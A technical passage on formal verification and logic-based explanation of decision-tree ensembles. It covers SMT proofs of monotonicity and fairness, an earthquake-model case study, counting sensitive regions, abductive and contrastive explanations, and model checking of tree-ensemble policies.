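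With three classes and averaged probabilities, the shortcut of checking each tree separately is unsound. Suppose one tree gives the classes probabilities (0.6, 0, 0.4) and another gives (0, 0.6, 0.4). The first tree outputs class 1 and the second outputs class 2, so both satisfy the property "never class 3". But their average is (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), so the ensemble outputs class 3. A majority vote cannot fail in this way, because the winning class always has at least one vote.

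The same caution applies to properties that compare two inputs. Under a majority vote, if no tree changes its class when a protected feature changes, the vote counts stay the same and the forest is fair. This argument fails when the forest averages probabilities. One tree's probability of approval may fall from 0.9 to 0.6 while another's stays at 0.3. Neither tree changes its class, but the average drops from 0.6 to 0.45, which is below the 0.5 threshold, so the forest rejects the loan.

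The two-class proof also shows how to train a model to meet a specification. A leaf violates the rule about recalled cars if a recalled car can reach it and it outputs "good buy". If the training program splits off the recalled cars at every such leaf and assigns them the other class, each tree satisfies the rule, and so does the ensemble.

Checking each tree of a boosted model separately is a sound way to prove monotonicity, because a sum of non-decreasing functions is non-decreasing. Kumar used this to prove that a 100-tree model's score never falls as shaking gets stronger. The 100 separate checks took 0.6 seconds, while a direct proof with two copies of the whole model took 480 seconds. The separate checks succeeded because the training algorithm had forced every tree to be monotonic. In an unconstrained model, a rise in one tree may offset a drop in another, so if a per-tree check fails,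 the two-copy query is still needed.

### Physical requirements for an earthquake model

Kumar's full study applies SMT to models trained on 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. The domain covers the observed range of each feature except for two outlying sites, and the proofs apply only within it. There are four requirements:

- A: the model predicts no sliding where groundwater is deeper than 5 m.
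- B: stronger shaking never lowers the score.
- C: the model predicts no sliding more than 2.5 km from a free face if the shaking is below 0.35 g.
- D: the same as C, but only for ground with a slope below 0.1%.

Any model that satisfies C also satisfies D, so checking D shows whether a violation of C persists where the model's output is constant. Kumar tested XGBoost models and explainable boosting machines (EBMs), which add up step functions that each use one or two features.

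| Model | Accuracy | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, unconstrained | 82.5% | violated | violated | violated | violated |
| XGBoost, monotonic in three features | 69.3% | violated | proved | violated | violated |
| EBM, unconstrained | 80.1% | violated | violated | violated | violated |
| EBM, monotonic in shaking | 70.5% | violated | proved | violated | violated |
| EBM, monotonic in all four features | 67.2% | violated | proved | proved | proved |

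The study shows that a solver can find violations that testing misses. Kumar evaluated the unconstrained XGBoost model on a grid of 1.6 billion points, about 33 million of which met C's condition, and found no violation of C. The solver Z3 found one in 0.19 seconds. The violations lie between 2.500 and 2.505 km from the free face, on ground with a slope below 0.05%, a region narrower than one step of the grid.

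Monotonic training repaired B but not A, because it constrains only the direction of a feature's effect. A score can fall steadily with groundwater depth and still be positive at 5 m if the other features raise it enough. The fully constrained EBM failed A by a small margin: the counterexample had a depth of 5.003 m and a predicted probability of 50.3%.

Kumar concludes that requiring physical consistency persistently lowers accuracy, since none of the 33 models tested combined more than 80% accuracy with all four requirements. Based on the table, B appears to account for most of this loss. Making the EBM monotonic in shaking alone lowered its accuracy by 9.6 percentage points. The other requirements can be met without retraining by capping the score at zero wherever the condition of A or C holds, which Kumar mentions only as a possible extension. A model that satisfies B would still satisfy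 it after capping, because stronger shaking can move a site out of the capped region but never into it. The cap for C would also not reduce accuracy on the recorded sites, because only four of them meet its condition and none of those slid.

Sato and colleagues also leave the model unchanged, but they place a filter in front of it that diverts dangerous inputs to other software. To build the filter, their method starts from a counterexample and extends a range around it, one feature at a time, as long as the solver finds further violations nearby. It then divides the range to cut out parts without violations, excludes the range from the query and runs the solver again. When the solver returns "unsatisfiable", the ranges contain every violating input, along with some harmless inputs that the filter diverts unnecessarily.

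### Counting the sensitive regions

A verifier gives the same answer whether a model has one faulty box or millions, so Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, count the faulty boxes. A box is sensitive if moving only the chosen features across at most *d* thresholds can change the model's score by more than a set gap. In their small example, two trees with four thresholds create nine boxes. With *d* = 1 and a gap of 80, two of the nine are sensitive because they are neighbours with scores of −15 and 70, a difference of 85.

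Six of the majority-vote Iris forest's 32 boxes are sensitive to sepal width if we count changes of class instead of changes in score. They form three pairs. Both boxes in each pair cover short sepals, and the box covering wider sepals is one of the forest's three-way ties.

Counting is much harder than finding one example. The direct method builds an algebraic decision diagram of the difference between two copies of the ensemble, but this soon exhausts memory. Naik and colleagues' tool, XCount, instead builds a smaller diagram for each pair of settings of the chosen features. The same box can be sensitive in several of these diagrams, so XCount merges them by random sampling to avoid counting it more than once. With the settings used in the experiments, its estimate has at least a 90% chance of being within 10% of the true count.

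For the benchmark, Naik and colleagues trained ensembles of 10 to 100 trees with depths of 3 to 6 on ten datasets. They usually tested eight randomly chosen features of each ensemble, one at a time, which gave 3,194 problems. XCount solved 1,552 of them within the limits of 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory per problem. Two general-purpose counters for propositional formulas solved fewer: Ganak, which is exact, solved 721, and ApproxMC solved 579. The direct diagram method solved 153. XCount failed on more than half of the problems with over 400 thresholds, a number that large ensembles easily exceed.

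Naik and colleagues used the counts to study regularization, which penalizes unnecessary complexity during training. On the Adult data, stronger penalties tended to reduce the number of sensitive boxes while accuracy stayed about the same. Comparing the models fairly required a single grid containing all their thresholds, because adding a threshold splits boxes and changes the count. Even then, the count doesn't measure how many people are affected, because it gives a box containing thousands of people the same weight as an empty one.

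### Counterexamples that no real input resembles

A solver can return any input that the formula allows, including impossible ones. Suppose we want to verify that the majority-vote Iris forest classifies every flower with petal length at most 1.5 as Setosa. The solver may return the flower (6.0, 3.0, 1.0, 2.0), which the forest classifies as Virginica. Its petals are twice as wide as they are long, unlike those of any flower in the dataset.

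Fairness checks have the same problem when features depend on one another. The Adult dataset records both sex and relationship, and "husband" is one of the relationship values. A pair of inputs that differ only in sex may therefore consist of a male husband and a female husband. The model treats the two differently, but female husbands hardly occur in the data.

The remedy is to use knowledge about real inputs to restrict the domain. In all 150 flowers of the Iris data, petal width is less than half of petal length. With the constraint "petal width ≤ petal length / 2", a petal length of at most 1.5 implies a petal width of at most 0.75, so the solver proves the property. Because this constraint links two features, checking one point per box is no longer enough, but SMT and mixed-integer solvers can handle the constraint directly.

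Experts cannot always write such constraints by hand. The mixed-integer framework of Varshney and colleagues searches for counterexamples close to the distribution of the training data. This makes the results more relevant, but deciding which inputs are close enough requires a statistical model of the data and a cut-off. If the cut-off is too strict, the search excludes rare inputs that do occur.

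Rare inputs are often important. Kumar's counterexamples to C lie in a region with only four recorded sites, but such sites are physically possible. The model is unreliable there because it had so little training data, and a data-aware search could exclude the violation for the same reason. It therefore helps to run both searches and report separately the counterexamples that only the unrestricted search finds.

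A proof that relies on a constraint also does not cover inputs that violate it. A faulty sensor, a data-entry error or an attacker can still produce an input describing a petal that is wider than it is long. The guarantee covers everything the model receives only if the deployed program checks the constraint and rejects any input that violates it.

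## Explaining a single prediction

A proof about every input does not explain why a model rejected a particular loan application. With a single decision tree, the obvious explanation is the branch the input followed. The conditions on that branch guarantee the output, but some may be unnecessary.

### Unnecessary conditions on a branch

*On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) gives the example of a tree that decides whether the weather suits tennis. The tree tests humidity first and outputs "play" if it is normal. If humidity is high, the tree tests the outlook and outputs "play" only when the sky is overcast. On a humid, overcast day, the tree follows the branch "humidity is high and the outlook is overcast". But it outputs "play" on every overcast day, so the outlook alone is enough to explain the prediction. The branch also wrongly suggests that high humidity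 is a reason to play, when in this tree it can only count against playing.

The tree has no removable node. It computes an OR of two conditions and must test one of them first. Testing the outlook first would only move the redundancy to rainy days with normal humidity.

The excess can be much larger. For example, a tree for the formula (*x*₁ ∧ *x*₂) ∨ … ∨ (*x*₁₉ ∧ *x*₂₀) might test the variables in order. If every pair in the input is (true, false) except the last, which is (true, true), the input follows a branch with 20 conditions, although the last two alone guarantee the output.

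Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva measured this redundancy in trees from two training programs. The first program's trees had a depth of 6 or less, and on average 32% of their branches had an unnecessary condition. The second program's trees were usually deeper, and the average was 47%. In one tree for a heart-imaging dataset, seven of the eight branches had unnecessary conditions. These seven covered 98% of possible inputs, and on average 65% of their conditions were unnecessary. The 2022 survey *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* points out that even trees optimized to be interpretable need such explanations.

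In a forest, an input follows one branch per tree, so listing the branches is even less helpful. In the majority-vote Iris forest, the first example flower, with measurements 6.0, 3.5, 1.4 and 0.2, follows three branches that together test sepal length and petal width. But sepal length affects only T1's vote, and T2 and T3 outvote T1.

### Abductive and contrastive explanations

Let *v* be the input, *c* its predicted class, *F* the set of features and κ the function that the model computes. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features *X* ⊆ *F* such that

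∀*x*: (⋀ᵢ∈*X* *x*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ) → κ(*x*) = *c*.

In words, every input that shares these feature values with *v* receives the same prediction. "Minimal" means that removing any feature from *X* breaks this guarantee. A set that gives the guarantee but may contain unnecessary features is a weak abductive explanation.

A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features *Y* ⊆ *F* such that

∃*x*: (⋀ᵢ∉*Y* *x*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ) ∧ κ(*x*) ≠ *c*.

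So some change to the features in *Y* alone alters the prediction, and no smaller part of *Y* is enough.

For the first example flower, petal width alone is an abductive explanation, because a width of 0.2 guarantees two votes for Setosa whatever the other measurements are. It is also a contrastive explanation, because raising the width to 1.0 and changing nothing else makes all three trees output Versicolor. There are no other explanations of either kind. Fixing the other three measurements does not guarantee Setosa, and changing them cannot change the prediction while petal width stays at 0.2.

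The boosted Iris model also classifies this flower as Setosa, but the only abductive explanation for its prediction is petal length. Both explanations are correct because each describes what its own model responds to, and two models can reach the same answer from different measurements. Neither shows what makes the flower a Setosa in nature.

### Freeing one feature at a time

The standard way to find an abductive explanation is a deletion algorithm. It starts with every feature fixed at its value in the input, which trivially guarantees the prediction. It then frees each feature in turn and uses the solver to search for an input that matches the remaining fixed values but receives a different prediction. If the query is unsatisfiable, no such input exists, so the feature is unnecessary and stays free. Otherwise, the algorithm fixes the feature again.

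The table shows the algorithm applied to another flower, with measurements 5.0, 2.5, 4.0 and 1.0. All three trees in the forest classify this flower as Versicolor.

| Feature to free | Values still fixed | Solver's answer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepal length | sepal width 2.5, petal length 4.0, petal width 1.0 | unsatisfiable | leave free |
| Sepal width | petal length 4.0, petal width 1.0 | unsatisfiable | leave free |
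| Petal length | petal width 1.0 | (5.0, 3.0, 5.0, 1.0) is Setosa | keep |
| Petal width | petal length 4.0 | (6.0, 3.0, 4.0, 0.5) is Setosa | keep |

The result is petal length and petal width. One pass is enough, because freeing more features only adds to the inputs the solver searches, so a feature that the algorithm keeps can't become unnecessary later.

The order affects which explanation the algorithm returns. If it frees petal length before sepal width, it returns sepal width and petal width, whose values also guarantee Versicolor. With a narrow sepal and a petal width of 1.0, T1 outputs Versicolor regardless of sepal length, and T3 provides the second vote.

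To find a contrastive explanation, the algorithm instead starts with every feature free and fixes each one in turn if the solver can still change the prediction. The features that have to stay free form the explanation.

The encodings described earlier provide the model's formula and the negated prediction that each question needs. The questions differ only in which feature values are fixed, so a solver can reuse what it has derived. On boosted trees, Izza and colleagues found that this reuse made a MaxSAT solver faster in 98.6% of cases, by a factor of 2.6 on average. With several classes, each question may require a separate search for every rival class. On one three-class dataset, starting with the rival classes that won most often in recent searches cut the average time for a contrastive explanation from 24.4 to 3.5 seconds.

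Some features can be dropped from an explanation without calling a solver. A shortcut by Audemard and colleagues, the developers of PyXAI, frees a feature and adds up the least favourable leaf values that the boosted trees can then reach, one from each tree. If the predicted class still wins, the feature can be dropped. This never drops a necessary feature, but it may keep unnecessary ones because there may be no input that reaches all those leaves at once. The result is therefore a weak explanation, which the deletion algorithm can then shorten.

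### How the two kinds determine each other

The flower in the table has two abductive explanations, {petal length, petal width} and {sepal width, petal width}, and two contrastive explanations, {petal width} and {sepal width, petal length}. Each abductive explanation shares at least one feature with each contrastive one.

This holds for every model. If an abductive explanation shared no feature with some contrastive explanation, all the features in the contrastive explanation would be free to change, so the prediction could change and the abductive explanation would not guarantee it. Conversely, any set of features that shares a member with every contrastive explanation guarantees the prediction. Otherwise, changing only features outside the set could alter the prediction, and those features would include a contrastive explanation that shares no feature with the set.

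A hitting set of a collection of sets shares at least one member with every set in the collection. The abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and vice versa. Given all explanations of one kind, an algorithm can therefore compute all explanations of the other kind without querying the model again.

For a single tree, the leaves give the sets to hit. Tree T1 classifies the same flower as Versicolor. T1's Setosa leaf requires a short, wide sepal, and only the flower's sepal width rules this out. Its Virginica leaf requires a long sepal and a petal width above 1.55, which either sepal length or petal width rules out. An explanation must rule out both leaves, so it needs sepal width and one of the other two features. The branch the flower follows gives {sepal length, sepal width}. The alternative, {sepal width, petal width}, does not correspond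 to any branch of T1.

A search restricted to the conditions on the branch returns a shortened rule such as "the outlook is overcast", which applies to many inputs, but it misses explanations that combine features from different branches. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) covers contrastive explanations restricted to a path as well as abductive ones.

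### The complexity of explaining

An explanation for a single tree's prediction can be found in polynomial time. To test whether a feature is necessary, the program stops fixing its value and looks for a leaf that has a different output and is consistent with the values still fixed. If there is one, the feature is necessary. Each test takes time proportional to the size of the tree. In the 2020 experiments, removing the redundancy from all branches of a tree took 0.06 seconds on average for the shallower trees.

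A related task is to decide whether a given feature, such as gender, occurs in any explanation of a prediction. *On Efficiently Explaining Graph-Based Classifiers* (2021) shows that this also takes polynomial time for one tree. The method lists the contrastive explanations, of which there is at most one per leaf with a different output. A feature occurs in some abductive explanation exactly when it occurs in some contrastive one, so it is enough to check whether the feature appears in this list.

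For a majority-vote forest, even checking a proposed explanation is hard. Izza and Marques-Silva prove that this problem is Dᵖ-complete, where Dᵖ is the class of problems that combine one question in NP with one in coNP. The coNP question is whether the explanation guarantees the prediction. Whether the explanation is minimal is in NP because one counterexample per feature is enough to confirm it.

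The hardness proof uses prime implicants. A prime implicant of a formula is a minimal AND of literals that makes the formula true. T1's formula for Versicolor, (*a* ∧ *b*) ∨ (¬*a* ∧ *c*), has three: *a* ∧ *b*, ¬*a* ∧ *c*, and the less obvious *b* ∧ *c*. Deciding whether a given AND is a prime implicant of an OR of ANDs is known to be Dᵖ-complete. Izza and Marques-Silva turn such a formula into the equivalent forest described earlier. The abductive explanations of a "true" prediction are then exactly the prime implicants that the input satisfies. A fast method for checking explanations of forests would therefore solve the prime implicant problem.

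Izza and colleagues show that checking a contrastive explanation of such a forest is also Dᵖ-complete. But the deletion algorithm needs only one solver call per feature, and these calls are usually fast in practice.

### Times and lengths on 31 datasets

In 2026, Izza and colleagues collected results for forests and boosted trees on 31 datasets, using an ordinary laptop. The table gives averages for seven of their majority-vote forests, each with 100 trees. Length is the number of features in an explanation.

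| Dataset | Features | Classes | Abductive: length | Abductive: seconds | Contrastive: length | Contrastive: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| threeOf9 | 9 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.03 |
| Iris | 4 | 3 | 2.0 | 0.03 | 1.3 | 0.13 |
| magic | 10 | 2 | 6.0 | 0.14 | 1.6 | 0.41 |
| vowel | 13 | 11 | 8.1 | 1.15 | 2.1 | 0.87 |
| spambase | 57 | 2 | 18.2 | 0.11 | 3.8 | 0.21 |
| sonar | 60 | 2 | 36.0 | 0.09 | 7.0 | 0.15 |
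| karhunen | 64 | 10 | 35.2 | 2.78 | 10.6 | 0.87 |

Abductive explanations took more than a second on average to compute for only two datasets, vowel and karhunen. Contrastive explanations took a second or less on average for every dataset. The number of classes seems to affect the time more than the number of features does. Sonar and karhunen have about the same number of features and similar explanation lengths, but karhunen has ten classes and took about 30 times as long.

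Boosted trees took longer. In 2022 experiments with 50 trees per class and a maximum depth of 3 or 4, the MaxSAT method averaged 3.2 seconds for abductive explanations and never needed more than 42. The SMT method averaged 16.7 seconds, and its slowest case took nearly 25 minutes (1,482 seconds). MaxSAT was also faster in the newer tests of scikit-learn's weighted-vote forests, where it finished within a minute while SMT sometimes reached its five-minute time limit.

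SMT did better on contrastive explanations, especially for small two-class models. Izza and colleagues suggest that this is because the solver finds a solution more often when searching for a contrastive explanation, and can start its next search from that solution. Searches for an abductive explanation often return "unsatisfiable", which leaves no solution to reuse.

These times are for shallow ensembles. Izza and colleagues recommend their method for tree depths up to about 6, with up to 100 trees per class.

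### When explanations are too long

An explanation with 36 of sonar's 60 features is correct but hardly helps a person. It is long partly because the fixed values must guarantee enough of the 100 votes whatever values the free features take, and a random forest is designed to spread its tests over many features. Shorter explanations may also exist for some sonar inputs, because the deletion algorithm finds a minimal explanation, which is not necessarily the smallest one.

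Two minimal abductive explanations of the same prediction can differ greatly in size. *ExplAIner* (2026), a paper on a query language for explanations, describes decision trees in which one input has exactly two abductive explanations. One consists of the first *n* features and the other of the remaining *p* features, and both are minimal however far apart *n* and *p* are.

The hitting-set relation gives a way to find a smallest set of features that guarantees the prediction. The algorithm keeps a list of known contrastive explanations, computes a smallest set containing at least one feature from each, and uses the solver to check whether this set guarantees the prediction. If it does not, the algorithm derives a new contrastive explanation from the solver's counterexample and repeats the process.

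For the flower with measurements 5.0, 2.5, 4.0 and 1.0, the list starts empty, so the first candidate is the empty set. This fails, and the algorithm may derive {petal width}. The next candidate, petal width alone, also fails, which yields {sepal width, petal length}. The smallest candidates that hit both sets combine petal width with either sepal width or petal length, and either pair passes. No smaller explanation exists, because every explanation must hit both sets and no single feature does.

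Smallest contrastive explanations are simpler to compute. The solver keeps as many feature values as possible unchanged while making a rival win. Izza and colleagues compared these with the minimal ones:

| Ensemble | Average length, minimal | Average length, smallest | Average seconds, minimal | Average seconds, smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority-vote forests | 3.00 | 1.79 | 0.31 | 1.55 |
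| Weighted-vote forests | 3.31 | 1.66 | 3.51 | 18.10 |
| Boosted trees | 1.88 | 1.52 | 1.30 | 4.30 |

Finding a smallest explanation took three to five times as long on average as finding a minimal one, and almost 100 times as long on two difficult datasets with weighted-vote forests. The main benefit is avoiding very long explanations. For weighted-vote forests, 6.3% of the minimal explanations had ten or more features, while none of the smallest explanations did. For boosted trees, the extra search often doesn't shorten the explanation, because the minimal explanation was already the smallest in 82.6% of cases.

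The smallest contrastive explanation is not always the most useful, because its size is the number of features that must change, regardless of how much they must change. It may also include a feature, such as age, that an applicant cannot change.

Another way to shorten an explanation is to weaken the guarantee. A probabilistic explanation requires only that

Pr(κ(*x*) = *c* | *x*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ for every *i* ∈ *X*) ≥ δ,

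where δ is a chosen level such as 0.95. For a single tree, a program can calculate this probability by adding up the shares of the remaining inputs that reach each leaf. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) found explanations of this kind that were noticeably shorter than the branches, with about five to nine features for most inputs.

The probability depends on the assumed distribution of inputs. Suppose the explanation for the same Versicolor flower is petal width alone. If each of the other measurements is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 cm, the forest predicts Versicolor with a probability of 79%. For the flowers in the Iris dataset with a petal width between 0.75 and 1.55 cm, it predicts Versicolor every time. The inputs that get a different prediction all have a short, wide sepal and a petal longer than 4.75 cm, and the dataset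 contains no such flower in that petal width range. At δ = 0.95, the explanation therefore fails under the uniform distribution but passes on the dataset.

### When one prediction has many explanations

A small tree can have more than a million explanations for one prediction. Suppose a tree tests *x*₁ to *x*₂₀ in turn and outputs "yes" if all of them are true. At the first *x*ᵢ that is false, it tests *y*ᵢ and outputs "yes" if *y*ᵢ is true and "no" otherwise. This tree has 41 leaves. For an input with all 40 variables true, the contrastive explanations are the 20 pairs {*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ}. An abductive explanation takes one variable from each pair, so there are 2²⁰ of them, each with 20 features.

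Choosing the smallest explanation does not help here, because all are the same size. A company could also choose a correct explanation that leaves out an embarrassing feature. For this tree, the 20 contrastive explanations are a less misleading summary than any one abductive explanation. In general, either kind can have the shorter list, and for a forest both lists can be too long to compute.

### Fixed values and impossible inputs

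The explanation "petal width is 0.2" is unnecessarily narrow, since any width up to 0.75 also guarantees Setosa. An algorithm can widen each fixed value into an interval, one feature at a time, while keeping the guarantee. For the Versicolor flower with petal length 4.0 and petal width 1.0, this gives "petal length ≤ 4.75 and 0.75 < petal width ≤ 1.65". *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026) presents a method called Onestep that calculates each limit directly by solving an optimization problem. With tree ensembles, the limits are always thresholds of the model, so a search over the thresholds also works. Widening the interval for one feature can limit how far another can be widened, so the order may again affect the result.

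An abductive explanation must also hold for inputs that never occur, unless the formula excludes them. Petal length alone is not an explanation for the first example flower, because the solver can combine a petal length of 1.4 with a petal width of 1.0. If the formula includes the earlier constraint "petal width ≤ petal length / 2", a length of 1.4 implies a width of at most 0.7, which guarantees Setosa. Petal length then becomes a second abductive explanation.

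Such a constraint never makes the smallest abductive explanation longer, because every set of features that was sufficient before is still sufficient. It can, however, make contrastive explanations longer. For this flower, changing petal width alone can no longer alter the prediction. The only contrastive explanation is now petal length and petal width together, which is closer to how real flowers differ.

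The guarantee also covers only the predicted class, as *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) points out in a study of explanations for a model's confidence. In the boosted Iris model, a petal length of 1.4 guarantees Setosa. For the first example flower, Setosa leads Versicolor by 1.126, which gives a probability of about 61% under the usual conversion from scores. With the same petal length but a narrow sepal, the lead can shrink to 0.082 and the probability to about 45%. If a bank treats uncertain cases differently, an explanation must also fix the features that keep the score high enough.

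### Comparison with explainers that use sampling

Anchor, a tool that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2018, searches for a short rule under which the prediction nearly always stays the same, with a default target of 95%. To find the rule, it varies the input many times and runs the model on the results. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes these rules as heuristic approximations of abductive explanations. Anchor does not need a formula, so it works with any model that it can run, including ensembles too deep for a solver to handle.

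Anchor does poorly when judged by the strict guarantee. The solver check mentioned earlier found that most of the tested heuristic explanations failed for some possible input. But a rule that is right 99% of the time also fails this test, and Anchor's rules are not meant to hold for every input. A fairer comparison measures precision, the share of inputs satisfying the rule that receive the same prediction, and coverage, the share of all inputs that satisfy the rule. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) reports both for random forests. In each cell below, the first number is for Anchor and the second is for PyXAI's abductive explanations.

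| Dataset | Conditions | Precision | Coverage | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 3.1 / 18.8 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.36 / 0.03 | 5.4 / 0.8 |
| autism | 2.5 / 11.2 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.08 / 0.11 | 12.5 / 0.1 |
| breast | 2.0 / 23.3 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.28 / 0.09 | 25.6 / 0.1 |
| cars | 2.2 / 4.9 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.21 / 0.19 | 5.9 / 0.4 |
| compas | 2.9 / 33.2 | 0.98 / 1.00 | 0.12 / 0.02 | 4.0 / 1.5 |

Anchor's rules were much shorter than PyXAI's, almost as precise, and usually applied to more inputs, so they are probably the better choice for someone who wants a rough idea of the model's behaviour. PyXAI's rules are longer partly because they list split conditions, several of which can concern the same feature. PyXAI's precision was 0.99 on two datasets, although a correct guarantee should score 1.00 against the model's own predictions. The errors in how PyXAI handles ties may explain the shortfall.

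Anchor did worse on single decision trees. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* found that Anchor's rules were neither precise nor short, whether the test inputs followed the training data or a uniform distribution. The rules often included features that did not appear on the input's branch.

Solvers are faster on models of moderate size. Izza and Marques-Silva's method was faster than Anchor on 8,438 of 8,746 inputs, and Anchor took 14 times as long on average. In 2026, Izza and colleagues also reported that rigorous explanations took less time to compute than Anchor's. Both comparisons come from developers of the solver-based tools, who focused on speed and did not compare how useful the explanations were to people. The 2026 comparison also used Anchor's default settings.

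A user can combine the two approaches by having a solver check the features from one of Anchor's rules. For the Versicolor flower, a sampler that uses data from real flowers might select petal width alone. The solver would return a counterexample such as (5.0, 3.0, 5.0, 1.0), for which the vote is tied and the forest predicts Setosa. The user can then decide whether such a flower is plausible enough to justify adding a second feature to the explanation.

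## Model checking a system that acts on a tree's decisions

The properties and explanations so far concern single predictions or pairs of predictions. When a program acts on a tree's output, that output affects the next input, so a fault may appear only after several steps that each look reasonable. Model checking uses exhaustive reasoning to determine whether all runs of such a system meet a specification.

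### States, transitions and invariants

A state assigns a value to each of the system's variables, and a transition is a possible step from one state to the next. A run starts in an initial state and follows transitions, and a state is reachable if some run arrives at it. A policy, also called a controller or strategy, maps each state to an action.

Suppose a system has one whole-number variable *x*, which starts at 0, and the policy is a tree with a single test. The action is to add 2 if *x* ≤ 2 and to subtract 1 otherwise. The only run is 0, 2, 4, 3, 2, 4, 3, and so on. The reachable set is {0, 2, 3, 4}, so *x* never becomes 7.

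An invariant is a condition that is true in every reachable state. Most systems have too many reachable states to list, so a proof normally uses an inductive invariant, which holds initially and which every transition preserves. In the example, "*x* ≤ 4" is inductive. It holds at 0, adding 2 to a value of at most 2 gives at most 4, and subtracting 1 from 3 or 4 gives 2 or 3. Since 7 is greater than 4, the system never reaches 7.

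The condition "*x* ≠ 7" is also an invariant, but it is not inductive, because 8 satisfies it and the next value after 8 is 7. The system never reaches 8, but a check of single steps cannot take that into account. The hard part of such a proof is usually finding a stronger condition that is inductive.

### Branches as guards

Model checkers commonly describe transitions as guarded commands. The guard is the condition under which a transition is possible, and the update gives the new values. With *x*′ for the next value of *x*, the example has two commands:

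- *x* ≤ 2: *x*′ = *x* + 2
- *x* > 2: *x*′ = *x* − 1

In general, the split conditions on a branch form the guard, and the action at the leaf determines the update. Exactly one branch applies to each state, so the policy always picks one action. If a translation error leaves a gap between the branches, runs end there and the model checker may certify an unsafe system.

The environment adds its own guards. *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search* (Schubert and Höller, 2026) describes the environment by operators, each with a guard, an action label and an update. An operator applies when its guard holds and the policy picks its label. Several operators can share a label, which expresses uncertainty about an action's result. On an icy road, for example, "drive" may take a truck to the next stop or past it, and a safety proof must cover both cases. If the policy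 is an ensemble, no single branch determines the action, so the policy's guard for an action is the ensemble's formula for that action.

A common specification for policies is the reach-avoid property, which consists of conditions that define the initial, unsafe and goal states. The policy is safe if no run from an initial state enters an unsafe state before it reaches a goal state. In the version Schubert and Höller use, the policy does not have to reach a goal state, so a robot that never moves may well count as safe.

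### Bounded model checking

Bounded model checking searches for a violation within *k* steps by using one copy of the variables for each point in time. Let *I* be the initial condition, *T* the transition relation and *B* the bad condition. The formula is

*I*(*x*₀) ∧ *T*(*x*₀, *x*₁) ∧ … ∧ *T*(*x*ₖ₋₁, *x*ₖ) ∧ (*B*(*x*₀) ∨ … ∨ *B*(*x*ₖ)).

In the example, *I*(*x*) is *x* = 0, *B*(*x*) is *x* = 7, and *T*(*x*, *x*′) is (*x* ≤ 2 → *x*′ = *x* + 2) ∧ (*x* > 2 → *x*′ = *x* − 1). A solution is a run that reaches 7. An "unsatisfiable" result proves that no run reaches 7 within *k* steps.

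The check can miss a fault if the bound *k* is too small. If the tree's threshold is 5 instead of 2, the run becomes 0, 2, 4, 6, 5, 7, and the formula is unsatisfiable for *k* = 4 but satisfiable for *k* = 5.

In a finite system, checking up to a large enough *k* determines whether the system can reach a bad state. The original example visits all its reachable states within three steps, so *k* = 3 is enough, but for large systems the necessary *k* is often unknown or impractically large. An alternative, *k*-induction, is to prove that after any *k* consecutive good states, the next state is also good. If *x* can only range from 0 to 10, this method proves *x* ≠ 7 with *k* = 4, because the longest sequence of good states that leads to 7 is 10, 9, 8. Without an upper limit on *x*, such sequences can have any length, so the method fails for every *k*.

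Unrolling takes a lot of computation for ensembles because each step needs its own copy of the model. With 100 trees and 50 steps, the formula describes 5,000 trees.

### Predicate abstraction

Predicate abstraction avoids unrolling by grouping states by which of a few conditions, called predicates, they satisfy. One group leads to another if at least one of its states has a transition into the other group. Every real run therefore follows a path through the groups, so the system is safe if no path reaches an unsafe group. A path to an unsafe group does not prove the system unsafe, because the path may combine transitions that no single run can take.

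With the predicates "*x* ≤ 2" and "*x* = 7", the original example has three groups: values up to 2, the value 7, and all other values. The first group leads to the third because 1 leads to 3, and the third leads to the second because 8 leads to 7. This path is spurious, since the system reaches neither 1 nor 8. A refinement step removes it by adding the predicate "*x* ≤ 4", the inductive invariant from before, which separates 3 and 4 from the larger values. No transition leads from a value of at most 4 to a larger one, so the search ends with a proof.

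Vinzent and colleagues developed a version of predicate abstraction for neural-network policies that includes only the transitions the policy takes. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, 2024) extends it to tree ensembles. For each pair of groups of states and each action, a solver must decide whether the first group contains a state in which the policy chooses that action and from which the action can lead to the second group.

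Jain and colleagues use Veritas, a specialised search tool by Devos and colleagues, for these queries. Veritas accepts only one interval per feature, but the queries contain relations between variables, such as *y* − *x* = 3, so the method turns each relation into extra trees. For each pair of values that violates the relation, such as *x* = 1 and *y* = 3, it adds a small tree that lowers the score of the action in question for that pair alone. The penalty is the lowest possible total score minus the highest. If totals lie between −2 and 5, the penalty is −7, so the action cannot beat its rivals for that pair.

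Listing the violations takes time exponential in the number of variables in the relation, but most relations in these problems involve few variables. For real-valued variables, the method instead lists combinations of intervals between the model's thresholds.

Jain and colleagues tested the method on ensembles of 5 to 30 trees that they had trained to imitate neural-network policies. The problems included stacking blocks, transporting packages, and Beluga, a simplified logistics task from Airbus. In Beluga, parts arrive by plane in one order and the factory needs them in another, so some must wait in racks. A state is unsafe if every rack is full.

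Veritas was at least ten times as fast as the general solvers Z3 and Gurobi, except on the smallest block-stacking problems, where Gurobi was competitive. The tree policies nearly always picked the same actions as their neural teachers and were usually much faster to verify. Some proofs took seconds for the trees, while verifying the teacher timed out after 12 hours. The new method was better than nuXmv, a general-purpose model checker, on about half of the benchmarks, and some of nuXmv's algorithms were better on others.

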